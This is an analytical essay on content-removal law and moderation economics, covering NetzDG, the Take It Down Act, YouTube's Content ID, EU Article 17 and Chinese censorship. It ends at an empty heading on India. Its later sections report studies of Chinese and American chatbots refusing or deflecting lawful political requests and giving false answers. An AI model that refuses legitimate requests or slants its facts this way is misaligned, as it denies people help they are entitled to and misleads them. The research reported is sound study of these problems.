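Some laws set a deadline for platforms to remove unlawful posts and make it expensive to leave them online. Germany passed one in 2017, the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which covered hate speech and other crimes. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has given platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the person in it reports that someone published it without consent. Both laws give companies a reason to change the threshold at which they remove posts, which can affect lawful posts too.

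### When removal is the cheaper mistake

Suppose a platform cares only about its own costs. Let p be the probability that a post is unlawful, L the cost to the platform of leaving an unlawful post up, and C the cost of removing a lawful one. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of p × L, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Removal is cheaper when

pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

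The platform therefore does best by removing posts whose probability of being unlawful is above C / (C + L). This threshold is 50% if both mistakes cost the same, and 1% if leaving an unlawful post up costs 99 times as much as removing a lawful one.

If 1,000 posts each have a 2% chance of being unlawful, and a platform loses €1 (C) for each lawful post it removes and €99 (L) for each unlawful post it leaves up, then leaving them all up would cost it €1,980 on average, and removing them all would cost €980. The platform would save an average of €1,000 by removing them all, which would delete about 980 lawful posts along with 20 unlawful ones.

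A platform's expected loss from leaving up a post it should have removed is usually far below the maximum fine, because it depends on the chance of having to pay. It also includes damages, legal fees and bad publicity. The cost of wrongly removing a post includes handling appeals and the money lost when annoyed users leave. This cost is higher in Germany, where users have sued successfully to get posts restored, than in the United States, where Section 230 blocks most such claims.

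The formula assumes that the platform knows p. A classifier's score can be used as p only if it matches the actual share of unlawful posts, so that about 2% of the posts that score 0.02, for example, are unlawful. The formula also treats every post separately, although deleting thousands of lawful posts may damage a company's reputation more than the sum of the individual mistakes. And some companies keep lawful posts up on principle or for political reasons. Meta raised its thresholds in January 2025 although no law required it to, so it evidently saw some disadvantage in wrongful removals.

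### How a deadline makes the estimate worse

A deadline can increase wrongful removals even if L and C stay the same, because the platform has less time to find out whether a post is unlawful.

Suppose 100 posts are reported and 20 of them are unlawful. At first glance they all look alike, so each has a p of 20%. After a few days of checking, a reviewer could sort them into 20 suspicious posts, 18 of them unlawful, and 80 that look harmless, two of them unlawful. If L is nine times C, the platform removes any post with a p above 10%. With time to check, it would remove only the 20 suspicious posts, including two lawful ones. If it had to decide at first glance, it would remove all 100, including 80 lawful ones.

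With a threshold of 50%, the hurried platform would instead leave every post up, including all 20 unlawful ones. A deadline makes decisions less accurate, and what the platform stands to lose from each kind of mistake determines which kind becomes more common.

Language models can read a post in seconds, so reading time is no longer the main problem. But a model can't determine from a nude photograph whether the person in it agreed to its publication, and the platform may wait days to hear from the people who know.

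A platform can also hide or demote a doubtful post while checking it. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for borderline cases. X did roughly this to Mekić, whose case shows why the platform should also tell the user when it does so.

### Germany's NetzDG

NetzDG applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. After a complaint, a network had 24 hours to remove an obviously unlawful post and usually seven days to remove other unlawful posts. The law relied on existing crimes, such as incitement to hatred, but the network had to decide whether a post amounted to one.

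*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) notes that the maximum fine under NetzDG was €50 million, but only for systematic failures. A single wrong decision therefore carried little risk. The best-known fines were for procedural failures, not for leaving particular posts up. Germany fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for an incomplete report on the complaints it had received, and later fined Telegram €5.125 million for lacking reporting channels and a legal representative in the country.

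NetzDG set no fine for removing lawful posts, and at first it gave their authors no right to appeal. A 2021 amendment required networks to review a decision if the author or the person who had complained asked. This made wrongful removals somewhat more burdensome for the networks and easier to correct.

By their own figures for the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of the items reported under NetzDG, Facebook 21% and Twitter 11%. These rates are far lower than critics had predicted, since they expected networks to delete nearly everything people reported. If these companies had used a threshold of 1%, they would probably have removed far more. The figures don't show how many of the removed posts were lawful, and they leave out posts that the networks removed under their own rules without a NetzDG complaint, perhaps more readily because of the law.

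A report by the Future of Free Speech project, whose figures Truong and colleagues reproduce, provides evidence of over-removal. The project tracked comments on Facebook and YouTube in three countries for two weeks in June and July 2023, when NetzDG still applied, and assessed whether the comments that disappeared had been lawful.

| Country and platform | Comments that disappeared | Share of these that were lawful |
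|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.6% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.5% | 98.9% |
| France, Facebook | 1.2% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.2% | 87.5% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.5% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.1% | 94.6% |

The figure of 99.7% is not an error rate. Truong and colleagues point out that commenters or a page's own moderators may have deleted some of the comments. Others may have been lawful but against the platform's rules, as most spam is.

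The comparison between countries is more informative, since neither France nor Sweden had a law like NetzDG. Lawful comments disappeared from YouTube almost twice as often in Germany as in France, which is consistent with the law causing over-removal. On Facebook, however, they disappeared about half as often in Germany. With only three countries and such different results, the table can't isolate the law's effect. NetzDG probably led to some over-removal, but there is no good evidence that it was as widespread as critics feared.

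France tried to go further with the Loi Avia, but its Constitutional Council struck down the deadlines in 2020. The Council objected that it is often unclear whether a post is unlawful, and that platforms would have to decide before a judge could. The DSA largely replaced NetzDG in 2024 and has no fixed deadline. Platforms must handle reports "in a timely manner", and they can become liable for illegal content if they know about it and don't remove it "expeditiously". L is therefore still well above zero, but a platform can defend taking a week over a difficult case.

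### What happens when a notice is false

Researchers have studied the effect of liability longest in copyright law, where a host that ignores a valid complaint can face large damages. In 2004 Sjoera Nas of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, posted a text by the writer Multatuli through ten internet providers. Multatuli died in 1887, so the copyright had long expired. Nas then complained in the name of an invented society that claimed to own the rights, and seven of the providers removed the text.

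*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, examined a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from more than 108 million that copyright owners and their agents had sent over six months. Nearly all concerned Google's web search, and automated systems had generated most of them. About 4% targeted material that clearly didn't match the work in the complaint. About 28% had features that raised questions about their validity, such as a possible right to use the material without permission.

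The researchers classed 4% of the 108 million requests, or more than 4 million, as plainly mistaken. Nearly a third were questionable, but a questionable request is not necessarily wrong. In interviews with the researchers, some online services admitted that fear of liability led them to remove material even when they doubted the complaint. American copyright law lets the person who posted the material send a counter-notice, after which the host can restore it unless the claimant sues. The services reported that people rarely used this right.

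### The Take It Down Act

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) covers public websites and apps that mainly carry users' content, as well as sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent, but not email. The person in the image, or someone they authorise, must send a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and briefly states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

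The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this duty, can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation. If it penalised one in 500 of the images that a platform wrongly left up, L would be about $106 from penalties alone. If removing a lawful image cost the platform $1, the platform's removal threshold would be just under 1%. The one in 500 and the $1 are invented, but the example shows how a small risk of a large penalty can justify removal on very weak evidence.

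Two details make the Take It Down Act less severe. A platform breaks it only by failing to "reasonably comply", so one honest mistake may not lead to a penalty. A removal request must also include any relevant information that would help the platform determine that there was no consent, which gives the platform some grounds for rejecting an unsupported claim.

The Act also protects a platform from lawsuits over a removal made in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. Summaries of the law often omit that this protection applies only if the facts make it apparent that the publication was unlawful. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expects the protection and the 48-hour limit to encourage a somewhat aggressive approach to removal. Because most American lawsuits over removals already failed, the protection probably changes little compared with the new penalty for leaving an image up.

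The Take It Down Act gives the person who posted the image no right to a notice, a reply or an appeal. In Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies AI-generated abuse images, objects that the law also has no penalty for bad-faith removal requests. Someone could use it against a lawful picture by a sex worker or a gay or transgender person, or against unflattering satire of a politician. Donald Trump has said he would use the law against speech about himself.

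A single false request could also affect more than one post, because the FTC advises platforms to use hashes to stop removed images from reappearing, and to share the hashes with services that other platforms use. Software could then repeat the mistake wherever the picture appears, as happened with the Colombian police cartoon in Meta's matching bank. The FTC also advises platforms to tell the person who requested a removal about the platform's decision, but doesn't mention telling the person who posted the image.

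### The case for speed

Victims have strong reasons to want a short deadline. Anyone who sees an intimate image can save it and post it elsewhere, so each hour online can make it harder to remove. Pfefferkorn's research found that victims fear the pictures will appear whenever someone searches for their name, which could lead them to lose a job, a university place or a relationship. Late removal is also harder to correct than mistaken removal, because a platform can restore a lawful picture but can't make people forget an intimate one they have seen.

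Platforms' voluntary efforts have also failed. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) describes an experiment led by Qiwei Li at the University of Michigan. The researchers posted on X 50 AI-generated nude images of people who don't exist, then reported them while posing as the people shown. They reported 25 as copyright violations, and X removed all of them within 25 hours. They reported the other 25 under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity, and all were still online three weeks later.

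The images were similar and on the same platform, so the difference is very hard to explain except by legal risk. The experiment covers only X, but it is strong evidence that victims can't rely on a company's stated policy. It also supports the critics, because X accepted 25 complaints from people who didn't exist. Li draws both conclusions and adds that victims still have to search for the images themselves and report them again on each new site.

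Truong and colleagues estimated how much the speed of removal matters by simulating the spread of posts among about 10,000 accounts, using a network based on Twitter. When illegal posts stayed up for less than nine hours on average, removal prevented at least 95% of their spread. Removal after an average of one day reduced the number of people who saw them by only about 60%. The model assumes that people are no more eager to share illegal posts than other posts. If they are more eager, delay does even more harm.

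The researchers also used 2024 records from the DSA's public database to calculate how long illegal content stayed up. The averages ranged from about six days on TikTok to 286 days on YouTube, though YouTube's figure mostly reflected copyright cases. Intimate images published without consent stayed on TikTok for about six days.

Platforms said they usually acted within 24 hours of a notice, so much of the delay probably came before anyone had reported the content. A deadline that starts with a report can't shorten that part of the delay. It helps most when victims find an image quickly but the platform ignores their reports, as X did in Li's experiment.

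The formula can also describe what would be best for people, if L is the harm to a victim and C is the harm to someone whose lawful picture is removed. For intimate images, L may well be 99 times C, which would make a 1% threshold right. That threshold would be much harder to defend for political insults, which NetzDG covered. This difference is the best argument for giving intimate images their own rule.

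Fast removal can still allow the person who posted the image a hearing. A platform could remove the image at once, ask the poster for an explanation, and have someone review the case while the image stays offline. In 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice required a similar sequence for Facebook's removals. Copyright's counter-notice procedure would be a poor model because it can force the claimant to sue to keep the material down. Few victims could afford to sue, and a lawsuit might draw more attention to the image.

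### The first months of enforcement

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. The agency opened a website for complaints on 19 May (FTC, 2026). It also warned 12 "nudify" sites, which use AI to create nude pictures of people, that they appeared to be breaking the law (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites*, 2026). In September, the FTC was still encouraging victims to report platforms that missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The FTC does not appear to have sued any platform under the Act so far.

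The Act also makes it a crime to publish such images. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports a 15-year sentence in September for a man whose crimes also included threats of violence. That case is not evidence of how platforms handle removal requests.

The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that if the FTC sues, a platform might argue that Section 230 still protects it. The platform might also argue that the removal duty doesn't cover deepfakes, because that part of the Act doesn't mention them separately, although the FTC's guidance treats them as covered. Or it could challenge the duty under the First Amendment. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws that punish people for publishing intimate images without consent, but those laws didn't require platforms to remove anything.

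Nobody outside the companies knows how often people have abused the process, since the Act doesn't require platforms to publish figures. Pfefferkorn wants them to report how many requests they receive, how many they reject and how many images they later restore. A platform that offers no appeal would restore almost no images however many mistakes it made, so its restoration figure would mean little.

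### One-hour orders and trusted flaggers

The EU's shortest deadline applies to terrorist content. Since June 2022, platforms have had one hour to remove it after an order from a national authority. This is much shorter than NetzDG's deadlines, but the platform doesn't have to estimate p, because the authority has already decided that the content is illegal. The platform must normally tell the user about the removal and keep the material for six months in case an appeal succeeds. Both the platform and the user can challenge the order in court. The risk of over-removal depends mainly on how carefully the authority decides. A platform may still remove similar posts on its own initiative to avoid further orders, and it must then estimate p itself. India's deadlines also follow official orders, but with weaker safeguards.

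Better notices also improve quick decisions. Under Article 22 of the DSA, national regulators accredit trusted flaggers, which are organisations that have expertise in a type of illegal content, are independent of platforms and report accurately. Platforms must give their notices priority but don't have to agree with them. If 95% of an organisation's past notices were correct, a platform has good reason to act quickly on the next one, even if its threshold for removal is high. Regulators can suspend a flagger that sends too many poor notices, whereas the Take It Down Act has no penalty for someone who repeatedly makes false requests.

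Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed people from seven trusted flaggers. One organisation had spent more than 200 hours on its application. Another could report only 20 web addresses at a time to Meta, and a third had to use a link that accepted only ten addresses and expired after an hour. Several had no extra money or staff for the work. The EU had 46 accredited organisations when the interviews began and ten more soon afterwards, so trusted flaggers can check only a tiny share of what people post.

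The interviews give only the flaggers' side, since the researchers didn't speak to platforms or regulators. One interviewee complained that large pages kept coming back after their owners used the DSA to challenge removals. That could mean platforms were giving in to persistent offenders, or that some of the flagger's reports were wrong. Sekwenz and colleagues also cite legal scholars who worry about public authorities acting as trusted flaggers. A police force could then get a post removed by reporting it, without issuing an order that a court could review.

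## Copyright filters and rules that keep disputed uploads online

Content ID, YouTube's copyright filter, has compared users' videos with copyright owners' files since 2007. It made 2.5 billion claims in 2025. EU law now makes such filters almost unavoidable for large platforms, and Germany has added a rule that keeps some disputed uploads online until a person has reviewed them.

### From reference file to lawsuit

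YouTube developed Content ID when Viacom, a media company, was suing it for $1 billion over videos that users had uploaded without permission. A claim can go through six stages:

1. Reference file. A copyright owner gives YouTube a recording or film and states which rights it holds, and in which countries. To get direct access, an owner needs exclusive rights to a large body of material that people often upload.
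2. Matching. Software compares each new upload with the database, much as hash matching does. With music, it looks first for the same recording and then for the same melody, so it can also find cover versions.
3. Claim. The owner's settings determine whether YouTube blocks the video, runs advertisements and pays the owner, or only tracks how many people watch. The setting can differ from country to country.
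4. Dispute. The uploader can object. The claimant then has 30 days to release the claim or insist on it, and the claim expires if the claimant does nothing.
5. Appeal. If the claimant insists, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant has seven days to respond. To win at this stage, it must send a formal copyright removal request. If the request is valid, YouTube takes the video down and gives the channel a strike.
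6. Counter-notification. The uploader can make a legal request to restore the video, and the claimant must then sue to keep it offline.

The claimant therefore decides the uploader's first two objections to its claim. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* explains that the company doesn't know who has licensed what and can't determine whether an exception applies, such as fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. The point about licences is a good one, but the Santa Clara Principles ask for a reviewer who wasn't involved in the original decision, and a claimant doesn't meet that standard. An uploader may also have to risk a strike before anyone else has to decide the dispute.

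### What a dispute rate of 0.51% means

The figures for 2025 come from YouTube's transparency report, as summarised in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

| Content ID in 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Owners with access | 7,626, of whom 4,454 used it |
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Share of all copyright actions on YouTube | 99.48% |
| Claims that earned the owner money instead of blocking or tracking | over 90% |
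| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12.8 million (0.51%) |
| Disputes that uploaders won | 67% |
| Appeals that uploaders won | 75% |
| Claims that reached the last stage | 10,698, of which under 1% led to a lawsuit |

YouTube has pointed to the low level of disputes since it first published such figures in 2021. Read that way, the figures suggest that the software is almost always right. Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, concluded from those first figures that "overblocking is real", because uploaders had won most of the millions of disputes.

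Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes in 2025. If 1% of all claims, or 25 million, were wrong, about a third of the wronged uploaders disputed successfully. If 10% were wrong, only one in 29 did. Both error rates are possible, so the dispute rate can't be used to determine how many claims were wrong.

A successful dispute doesn't always mean the claim was wrong. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* counts a dispute as won if the claimant doesn't respond in time. In Berkowitz's (2023) small study of 29 successful disputes, 21 were won this way. Some of those claimants may have had a good case but decided it wasn't worth pursuing.

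Many wronged uploaders probably stay silent. Pixel Envy's *YouTube’s Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online* quotes a paper in which EFF says that creators give up advertising income and re-edit lawful videos rather than risk their accounts. EFF adds that creators can't protest by leaving, because no other site offers a comparable audience.

Other uploaders may not care enough to dispute a claim. Someone who doesn't make money from a holiday video loses no income when a record label puts advertisements on it. Uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals that owners requested through YouTube's ordinary web form, almost 20 times the rate for Content ID claims. False requests are more common through the web form, but people also have more reason to object when their video has been removed.

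YouTube has also made it easier for creators to resolve a copyright claim without disputing it. Rijo (2026) reports in *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* that in November 2026 YouTube began letting creators outside the European Economic Area replace a claimed song with an AI-generated instrumental. A creator with a good defence might prefer that to waiting a month for the claimant's reply, and YouTube's statistics would then not record a dispute.

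### A test with recordings that nobody should claim

Researchers can measure errors without waiting for complaints. For the preliminary draft *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) uploaded thousands of private videos, each with a blank screen and music whose legal status they knew.

Content ID claimed only 55% of 4,000 copyrighted recordings, but when it claimed one, it named the right work 97.9% of the time. It claimed more than 90% of the recordings from the three major record companies and fewer than 60% of those from independent labels, probably because many independent recordings aren't in the database.

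The researchers also uploaded 790 recordings of classical works that were out of copyright. The performers had released the recordings under licences that exclude them from Content ID under YouTube's rules. Content ID claimed 359 of them (45%). In those claims, it usually identified the composition correctly but always matched the recording to someone else's performance.

That 45% is the share of free recordings that received a claim, not the share of claims that are wrong. Classical music is also especially hard for filters, since hundreds of musicians record the same notes. The error rate across all 2.5 billion claims is probably much lower.

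Some of the mistakes came from the information claimants had entered in the database. One claimant, LatinAutorPerf, appeared in 81 of the 417 claims on the free recordings. A piece by Joseph Haydn was listed under the name of Béla Bartók. Owners don't have to enter a copyright's expiry date. In a separate test of works still protected in Europe but no longer in the United States, 49% of the claims covered the United States.

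Better matching software wouldn't correct a false ownership entry. It also wouldn't recognise a parody, because a fingerprint doesn't reflect context. The audit didn't test parodies or other exceptions, so there is no comparable error rate for them.

### Article 17 and the Polish challenge

Article 17 of the EU Copyright Directive of 2019 makes large sharing platforms directly liable for protected works that users upload without permission. A platform can avoid liability if it makes its best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that owners have identified, acts quickly on notices, and tries to prevent repeat uploads. In the cost formula for removal deadlines, this liability raises L, the cost of leaving an unlawful upload online. The article also forbids platforms from blocking lawful uploads, including quotations, parodies and pastiches.

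Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the filtering duty, arguing that it violated freedom of expression. The Court refused in April 2022, but in its *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022) it agreed with Poland that platforms must in effect check uploads before publishing them, and that they need software to check so many files. It also agreed that this restricts users' freedom of expression. According to The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022), the Court saw no workable alternative to automatic tools.

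The Court nevertheless upheld the duty because Article 17 limits it. Platforms only have to look for works that owners have given them enough information about. They don't have to block an upload if they would need to assess the facts and the copyright exceptions themselves to tell that it was unlawful. Users must be able to complain when a platform blocks something by mistake.

The Court said that a filter that "might not distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful uploads, and so might block lawful ones, would violate freedom of expression. It didn't say how many mistakes are too many, or how to measure them.

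Copyright exceptions also vary between EU countries, as the Court noted, so the same video can be lawful in one and unlawful in another. This suggests that a platform may block obvious copies automatically but should leave doubtful uploads online until someone has assessed them. The Court left the method to national law.

### Germany's presumption for short clips

Germany had already written such a rule. Its law on the copyright liability of sharing platforms, reproduced in GEMA's *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (GEMA collects royalties for German composers), has applied since August 2021. The law presumes that an upload is permitted if it meets three conditions:

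- It contains less than half of another person's work, though it may show a whole picture.
- It combines that work with other material.
- It uses only a minor amount, or the user has marked it as legally permitted.

"Minor" means up to 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text or 125 kilobytes of a picture, in an upload that makes little or no money. The platform must put the upload online and tell the owner, who can complain. An impartial person, not software, must decide the complaint within a week. The platform isn't liable for the upload in the meantime, so it has no financial reason to block it as a precaution.

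Suppose that on 1 March someone uploads a two-minute parody of a film that includes 12 seconds of the original, and earns nothing from the video. The film's owner has set Content ID to block matches.

YouTube's usual procedure blocks the parody at once. The parodist disputes the claim that day, but the owner can wait until 31 March to reject the dispute. The parodist appeals, and on 7 April the owner sends a removal request, which brings a strike. The parodist files a counter-notification. Under American law, YouTube then restores the video after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner sues, by which time the parody has been offline for seven or eight weeks. Because the video is blocked, the parodist could have gone straight to the appeal and saved a month, but would have risked the strike sooner.

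Under the German rule, the video goes online on 1 March. If the copyright owner complains the next day, someone must decide by 9 March whether it is a parody. If it is, it stays up, and the platform owes the author of the original work a payment. If the uploader has only added a funny title and some music to the clip, the use is no longer presumed to be permitted, and the platform must block the video.

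If the parodist used a 20-second clip or earned a living from the channel's videos, they would have to mark the upload as permitted to get the same protection. Specht-Riemenschneider, a law professor who advised the German parliament on the bill, noted that the government had considerably weakened users' power to mark uploads since an earlier draft.

A trusted owner can require the platform to block a video until the complaint has been decided. To do so, the owner must have a person check the video, and must declare that the presumption is wrong and that leaving the video up would do significant economic harm. Owners can also exclude films and broadcasts from the presumption until their first showing is over, which matters most for live sport.

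### Who pays for a false claim

YouTube can withdraw Content ID from owners who repeatedly make mistaken claims, and it can penalise uploaders who abuse the dispute process. But an approved company can act for clients whom YouTube hasn't approved. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) describes how someone used the distributor Vydia's access to claim videos by the singer Murphy Campbell. The songs had been out of copyright for more than a century.

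YouTube's other copyright tools are open to more people. In October 2026 a company called Media Nov Records filed a removal request, not a Content ID claim, saying it owned Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube took the video down, gave her channel a strike and rejected two appeals, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). The company withdrew the claim within minutes when a reporter from 404 Media wrote to it. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) describes public complaint as one of the main ways creators fight back, though it works best for people who can attract attention.

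The German law goes further than YouTube's rules. A platform must temporarily exclude anyone who repeatedly claims rights to other people's works or to works that are out of copyright. Anyone who makes such a claim deliberately or carelessly must compensate both the platform and the user. American law requires proof that the claimant knew the claim was false, which is hard to show if software sent the claim. Suing a small company abroad would still be difficult for someone like Shokin.

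If someone falsely claims a work that is free for everyone to use, the German law also requires the platform to do its best to keep that work from being blocked again. This corrects the mistake for everybody, whereas each successful appeal over the Colombian police cartoon restored only one copy. The law also penalizes users who repeatedly mark uploads as permitted when they aren't, by temporarily taking away their option to mark them.

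### Objections, and the missing evidence

Rightholders opposed the rule while Germany was preparing it. Fifteen seconds can contain the best-known part of a song or the only goal of a match, and on a site built around short videos that may be all viewers want. A popular video may also get most of its views within a week, before anyone decides the complaint. Rightholders also have to watch for new uploads and complain about each one, although the infringement isn't their fault.

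Critics also argued that Germany had in effect created a new copyright exception, which EU law doesn't allow a single country to do. Specht-Riemenschneider rejected this, because the presumption lasts only until the complaint is decided, and a clip that isn't a quotation, parody or similar use remains unlawful however short it is. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, commenting on an earlier draft, saw protecting minor uses as a way to implement Article 17's ban on blocking lawful uploads. The Polish judgment has since strengthened that argument, though the Court didn't rule on the German law or its 15-second limit.

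The practical objections are harder to dismiss, but their strength depends on what share of the clips that stay up are lawful, which nobody seems to have published. A week's delay in removing the rest is reasonable if nine in ten are lawful, but if most are just highlights from films and matches, the delay harms owners a great deal to protect a few parodies. There also appears to be no study of how many uploads have stayed online because of the presumption, how many complaints owners make or how often they win. YouTube's worldwide totals don't provide these figures. Researchers could study this, because the law entitles them to data from platforms about automated blocking.

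The rule also leaves two large gaps. First, it covers only extracts that users combine with something else, so it does not protect complete recordings like the 790 in the audit. People who upload such recordings have to rely on ordinary complaints and the penalties for false claims. Second, it restricts only blocking, whereas owners use more than 90% of Content ID claims to earn money. If a studio leaves a parody online but takes its advertising income, the presumption does not help the parodist recover the money.

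## Filtering ordered or run by governments

Content ID searches for material that copyright owners specify. Platforms also filter on behalf of governments, and a user's chance of contesting the result depends largely on how the government gives its instructions. China's government sets broad categories and makes companies find the posts that fit them. Indian officials send platforms notices about particular posts. EU law mainly regulates how platforms enforce rules, including their own, but the US government calls this censorship too.

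### China's rules and the companies that apply them

Chinese companies must monitor their own platforms and remove forbidden posts, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can fine them or shut them down if they fail. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, call this delegated enforcement. The forbidden categories are vague. The rules for AI services, for example, prohibit "undermining national unity and social stability". Because platforms can be punished for leaving up forbidden posts, they have good reason to remove posts that are probably permitted too.

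Chinese censors don't try to delete all criticism. Earlier research summarised in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that harsh criticism of the government often stayed online, while posts that could help people organise were much more likely to be removed. Rulers can use criticism to learn about corrupt officials and unpopular policies.

Keyword lists can't easily make that distinction, and users get round them with puns, code words and historical comparisons. So companies and officials also employed tens of thousands of people to monitor online opinion, but the work was too slow, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). Classifiers can sort more posts than people can, but an LLM is better at recognising indirect meaning.

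In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked dataset of 133,000 pieces of content, with instructions for an LLM to find the sensitive ones. The model had to flag anything about Taiwanese politics and any reports of military movements, exercises or weapons. It also had to flag political satire, including historical analogies that make a point about "current political figures". An LLM could flag a story about a dead emperor as a comment on a living leader even if the story contained no forbidden word.

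The dataset is good evidence of what its makers wanted to find, but it doesn't identify them, and it includes no error rate or count of posts that any platform removed.

### A test with a limit on refusals

China also regulates what chatbots write. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment before they release an AI service that could influence public opinion. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in effect since November 2025, describes how to test such a service. The company compiles three banks of questions and tests the model on a random sample from each.

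| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Questions that test the content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of 31 listed risks |

The listed risks start with incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image, but also include sex discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week.

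The second bank of questions prevents a company from passing by refusing everything. It must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The 5% limit sets a numerical cap on excessive caution. Neither the Santa Clara Principles nor the EU Court of Justice's judgment on copyright filters sets such a cap.

The ceiling on refusals does little for someone who wants to read criticism. If a model answers a question about Chinese history with the official version, that doesn't count as a refusal, and the answer will probably pass the content test too. The company also writes the test questions itself. It must give users a way to complain and set a time limit for handling complaints, but the standard doesn't provide for independent review.

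The refusal percentages appear in an appendix of reference methods. The editors of the English translation doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while its AI companies compete so fiercely. The companies still have a strong reason to pass the standard's tests. Pan and Xu cite a report that CAC teams audited models with particular attention to politically sensitive questions.

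### What the models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the questions, and DeepSeek refused about 36%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general difference in quality or caution can't explain all of the gap on political questions.

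Some answers left out the main facts or replaced them with false ones. One Chinese model described internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But the rate was only about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, which are also Chinese, and weak models often invent facts, so these errors are less convincing evidence of censorship than the refusals. Seven of the nine models date from 2023.

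Liu and colleagues asked newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, changing only the place names and the word for the government between requests. The table shows how often the models refused the English requests.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
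| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The model Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in Chinese cities. The requests were otherwise identical, so general caution can't explain the difference.

The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to help organise people and 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government. This resembles what the earlier research found on social media. However, the models also refused 42% of requests to criticise the government without organising anyone, a broader pattern of refusal than that research would predict. Three of the four could recognise about 95% of the time that such criticism wasn't organising anyone, so their refusals weren't caused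 by a failure to tell the difference. Their makers may have found it safer to block both.

The models refused outright less often in Chinese than in English, but about 23% of their political answers in Chinese deflected the request, for instance by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. A regulator or researcher who counted only refusals would miss these deflections.

Neither study proves that Chinese law caused the refusals. The American models were also more cautious about China, although the CAC doesn't regulate them. That caution may have been meant to protect the user, since organising a petition there can be dangerous. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures and found that Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. It also warns that some apparent refusals occur only because the model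 has no information about the person.

Chinese censorship can also reach foreign models through their training data. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* reports that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, closely match state-coordinated media, about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. Fortune (2026) reports that an American model gave a more pro-Beijing answer after the same researchers trained it on only 6,400 state-scripted news items. Citizen Lab's *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM* (2025) warns that models trained on censored text are more likely to agree with the state.

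This could matter for moderation elsewhere if a platform uses a Chinese model to judge posts. In Majumdar and colleagues' test on Bluesky, the Chinese model Qwen 3.5 mostly agreed with Google's Gemma 4, but the test wasn't designed to measure how they treat Chinese politics. A chatbot's refusal is also harder to detect than the removal of a post, because other people can notice a missing post but only the user sees the refusal.

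### India's Sahyog portal

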